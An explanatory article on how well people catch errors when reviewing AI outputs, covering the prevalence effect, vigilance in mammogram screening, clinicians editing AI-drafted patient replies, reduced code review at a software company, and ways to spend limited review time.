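Even a reviewer who keeps her skills may get few chances to use them, because most AI outputs in routine work are right. An emergency physician, by contrast, sees serious illness often. Participants in experiments also see errors often, because researchers plant them. In several studies, researchers put errors in a fifth to a half of the items. Participants have few items to check and sometimes plenty of time. Someone who checks AI drafts for a living may get hundreds a day, nearly all of them good, and she rarely hears about the bad ones she approved.

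### Two errors a day

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs in an eight-hour day and 1% of them are wrong. She has 2.4 minutes for each output and sees two errors a day. If she catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 3% of the correct outputs, she fixes slightly less than one error a day and spoils about six correct outputs, so only about one in eight of her changes is a correction.

The rarity of errors also makes her catch rate slow to measure. If c is the catch rate and m is the margin of error, the usual formula for 95% confidence is:

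**errors needed = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / m²**

For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that comes to 96 errors. At two a day, collecting them takes 48 working days, or about ten weeks. Somebody also has to closely recheck all 9,600 outputs from those weeks to find the errors she approved. If a second expert rechecks only a random tenth of them, he will find one error every five days and need 480 working days, almost two years. By then the hospital will probably have a new version of the AI system, and the reviewer's own habits may have changed through long use.

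Pooling the records of ten reviewers would supply 96 errors in about five days, but it would give only the team's average, so one poor reviewer could go unnoticed.

A hospital can test a reviewer sooner by planting errors, because it already knows where they are. If it replaces eight good outputs a day with faulty versions, it has 96 test errors after 12 days, and nobody has to recheck the other outputs to find mistakes. The hospital does need a way to stop the faulty versions from reaching patients when the reviewer approves them.

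However, the planted errors raise the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 5%, which may make her more watchful than usual. Planting one a day would raise it only to 1.5%, but the test would take 96 days. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the system's own, so the hospital would have to compare the two kinds.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

In visual-search experiments, people look through a series of images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. They miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. After a long run of images without a target, people may stop searching sooner and may want stronger evidence before reporting one.

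A reviewer can reasonably want stronger evidence before changing an output when errors are rare. Suppose the reviewer with a 40% catch rate and a 3% false-change rate keeps the same ability to recognise errors (a d′ of about 1.6) and wants as many outputs as possible to be correct after review. If 30% of the outputs are wrong, her best threshold gives a catch rate of about 60% and a false-change rate of about 9%. If only 1% are wrong, her best threshold gives a catch rate of about 2%, because almost everything that looks wrong to her is correct.

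That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. With 1% of outputs wrong, a catch rate of 40% would be the best choice if missing an error did about 17 times as much harm as spoiling a good output. A hospital may well weigh the harms that way, but the reviewer won't know this unless someone tells her.

The prevalence effect suggests that studies with many planted errors overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in routine work. The size of the overstatement is uncertain, because finding a weapon in a picture is a different task from finding a false statement in a discharge summary. A reviewer who has to compare each statement with the record may depend less on a general impression.

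### The laboratory and the clinic

Experiments can also make experts look worse than they are. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread screening mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read there. The researchers had enriched both sets, so they differed from an ordinary screening list. They compared the radiologists' recommendations to call women back for tests with those made in the clinic for the same images.

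On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035). They also differed less from one another in the clinic, so experiments may exaggerate the gap between good and bad reviewers.

This finding is compatible with the prevalence effect because the two concern different things. A laboratory study with many planted errors may lower a reviewer's threshold for flagging an output, which raises her catch rate. The lack of real patients also makes her less careful, which reduces her ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The two biases could partly cancel out, but these results don't show which is larger in a given study of AI review.

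The evidence is also limited. Nine radiologists took part, and they worked without AI. If the researchers had picked some of the cancers because radiologists had found them in the clinic, the comparison would have favored the clinical readings.

### Does attention fade over a session?

People who watch for rare events often detect fewer of them as time passes. Researchers have observed this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in tasks such as inspecting goods on an assembly line and screening baggage. Reading mammograms looks like a similar task, since screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. That is close to the 1% error rate in the reviewer example.

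Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether the decline matters in practice. Their trial ran at 46 English screening centres between December 2012 and November 2014 and covered almost 1.2 million women. Two readers examined each woman's mammograms, in batches with a median size of 35. In a random half of the batches, both readers went through the women in the same order, and in the other half one reader worked in reverse. If attention faded, two readers working in the same order would both be least attentive for the same women, and reversing the order for one of them would catch some cancers that both would otherwise have missed.

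Having readers view cases in opposite orders made no detectable difference to cancer detection. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from 0.02 percentage points fewer cancers to 0.04 more. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of one extra cancer per 2,000 women.

In an unplanned analysis of individual readers, cancer detection stayed level from the first case in a batch to the fortieth, while the share of women the readers wanted to call back for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. If the readers had merely stopped paying attention, they would have missed some cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers may start with such a low threshold for calling women back that they can raise it with little loss in cancer detection.

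Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, and in laboratory studies the vigilance decrement is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes. Longer sessions without a break might therefore show a decline that this trial missed. The researchers also didn't record breaks, working hours or fatigue.

The result still counts against the idea that experts can't keep looking for something rare. But these readers had help that most reviewers of AI outputs lack. Each had to read at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test, and every month their centres reviewed the cancers that had appeared between screenings, so the readers could learn what they had missed. They also had no AI answer suggesting that there was nothing to find.

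### Alerts and drafted replies

A reviewer can also face too many warnings. Prescribing software alerts doctors to possible problems such as drug interactions, and doctors override most of the alerts. A high override rate doesn't by itself mean that they are careless. If only five of 100 alerts matter, a doctor who overrides 92 may have acted on all five. But a doctor who picked eight alerts to act on at random would have the same override rate and would miss all five about two times in three. Someone has to work out which alerts mattered to judge whether a doctor overrode the right ones.

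When AI drafts replies to patients, much of the work is editing. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing clinicians at a large American hospital would have to do. They collected 146,000 conversations from its messaging system, used about 144,000 to train models, and ran their tests on three sets of 100 to 300 messages.

In these tests, a language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message, and identified what the clinician would have to delete or add to turn the draft into that reply. Nobody edited the drafts. For one set of 300 real messages, the clinicians wrote their replies without the usual time pressure. Three small open models, given only minimal instructions, drafted replies to these messages. About 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies, and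 the drafts contained about 26% of what the clinicians had written.

These figures probably overstate the amount of editing, because a clinician may be happy to send a sentence she wouldn't have written herself. Two good clinicians would also write different replies. The models did better when the comparison covered only the kinds of content in a reply, such as a question about symptoms or a plan for treatment.

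Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI draft said that the medication might require some adjustment of her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Editing the draft's wording would not have produced that question, because the physician had to think about the patient afresh.

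Dartmouth also reports that editing a draft may take physicians longer than writing a reply themselves, but the researchers have not yet measured the editing time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only once physicians have to edit less than 30% of the content.

Trials in working clinics give a better idea of the time involved, though they used GPT-4, now an old model. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one pilot, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. In another, with 162 clinicians, the time spent reading and replying didn't change, but the clinicians reported less mental strain. In a third, physicians spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer.

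*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a wider set of 35 studies. Clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

A clinician who reads a draft and decides not to use it keeps its errors from reaching the patient, but she has still spent time on it. Clinicians can also miss errors even when they edit a draft heavily, as the experiment with faulty replies showed.

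### Twice as much code per reviewer

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what, so researchers can use them to study what happens when AI increases the volume of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

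By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI. The company's total volume had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
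| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled, and the pull requests were also larger. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading, and most of the extra work got a quick approval or no human review.

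After adjustment for size, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first review to acceptance. The decline in human review affected all the company's code.

The obvious measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, though it means the share not accepted rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

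A flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden rise in faults that developers notice and undo. It reveals little about faults that nobody notices, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and developers revert 40% of those, or 2% of all changes, leaving 3% faulty and still in the product. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 10% and developers revert only 20% of those, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share left in the product rises to 8%.

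Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of these fixes may have repaired faults in the new AI-written code, or developers may have used their extra capacity to fix old problems, but He and colleagues couldn't tell which. They did find that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. None of these measures covers outages or how hard the code will be to maintain.

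This was one company with an unusually generous budget for AI tools, and it had no comparison group that kept its old review habits. Public projects give mixed evidence on whether AI-written code gets less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people.

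### How to spend limited review time

A reviewer who lacks the time to check every output properly can check them all briefly, check a random sample closely, or closely check those that some signal flags as doubtful. Suppose she has 1,000 minutes to review a week's 1,000 outputs, ten of which are wrong. A one-minute check catches 30% of the errors it covers, and a five-minute check catches 80%. The signal flags 200 outputs, including six of the ten errors. On average, she would catch 3 errors by checking everything briefly, 1.6 by closely checking a random 200, and 4.8 by closely checking the flagged 200.

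| | Everything, briefly | Random sample, closely | Flagged outputs, closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors among them | 10 | 2 on average | 6 |
| Errors corrected | 3 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Good outputs spoiled, at a false-change rate of 3% | 30 | 6 | 6 |

Closely checking the flagged outputs works best here, but only because the flags include enough of the errors. A brief look at every output corrects 30% of the errors. A close check corrects 80% of the errors in the outputs it covers, so checking flagged outputs does better only if they contain more than 37.5% of all errors. Flags no better than chance would include 20%, the same as the random sample.

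Skimming works best when the flags are poor and errors are visible at a glance, such as a misspelled drug name. It works poorly when finding an error takes a minimum amount of work. If the reviewer has to open a transcript and a one-minute look catches only 5% of errors, she would correct one error every two weeks by skimming, but about three in the same time by closely checking random samples. Random checking corrects more errors than either skimming or checking flagged outputs only if skimming is this unproductive and the flags are worse than chance.

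Counting false changes can alter the ranking. In the table, skimming everything corrects three errors but spoils 30 good outputs. This lowers accuracy, so it is worth doing only if an error does at least ten times as much harm as a false change. Checking the flagged outputs also spoils slightly more outputs than it corrects in this example, though a five-minute check would probably have a lower false-change rate than a one-minute look.

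Flags should also weaken the prevalence effect for a reviewer who sees only flagged outputs, because errors make up 3% of those outputs, compared with 1% overall. But the flags may miss the errors that matter most. If they depend on the AI system's own uncertainty, they will miss any error that the system makes with high confidence.

With enough staff, an institution can closely check everything twice, but most of the second checks find nothing. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms. Second readers, who didn't know the first readers' decisions, found 82 more, about one for every 1,200 mammograms they read. They also called back 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. The Swedish screening trial avoided many second readings by reserving them for women with high AI risk scores.

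The software company moved in the same direction late in the study, when it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Checking a random sample of the skipped outputs can reveal errors the flags miss, but slowly. In the example, the 800 unflagged outputs contain four errors, so a reviewer who closely checks 20 of them each week will find one about every ten weeks. If the system got worse and 5% of the unflagged outputs were wrong, she would find about one a week, and the hospital would have a reason to look further.
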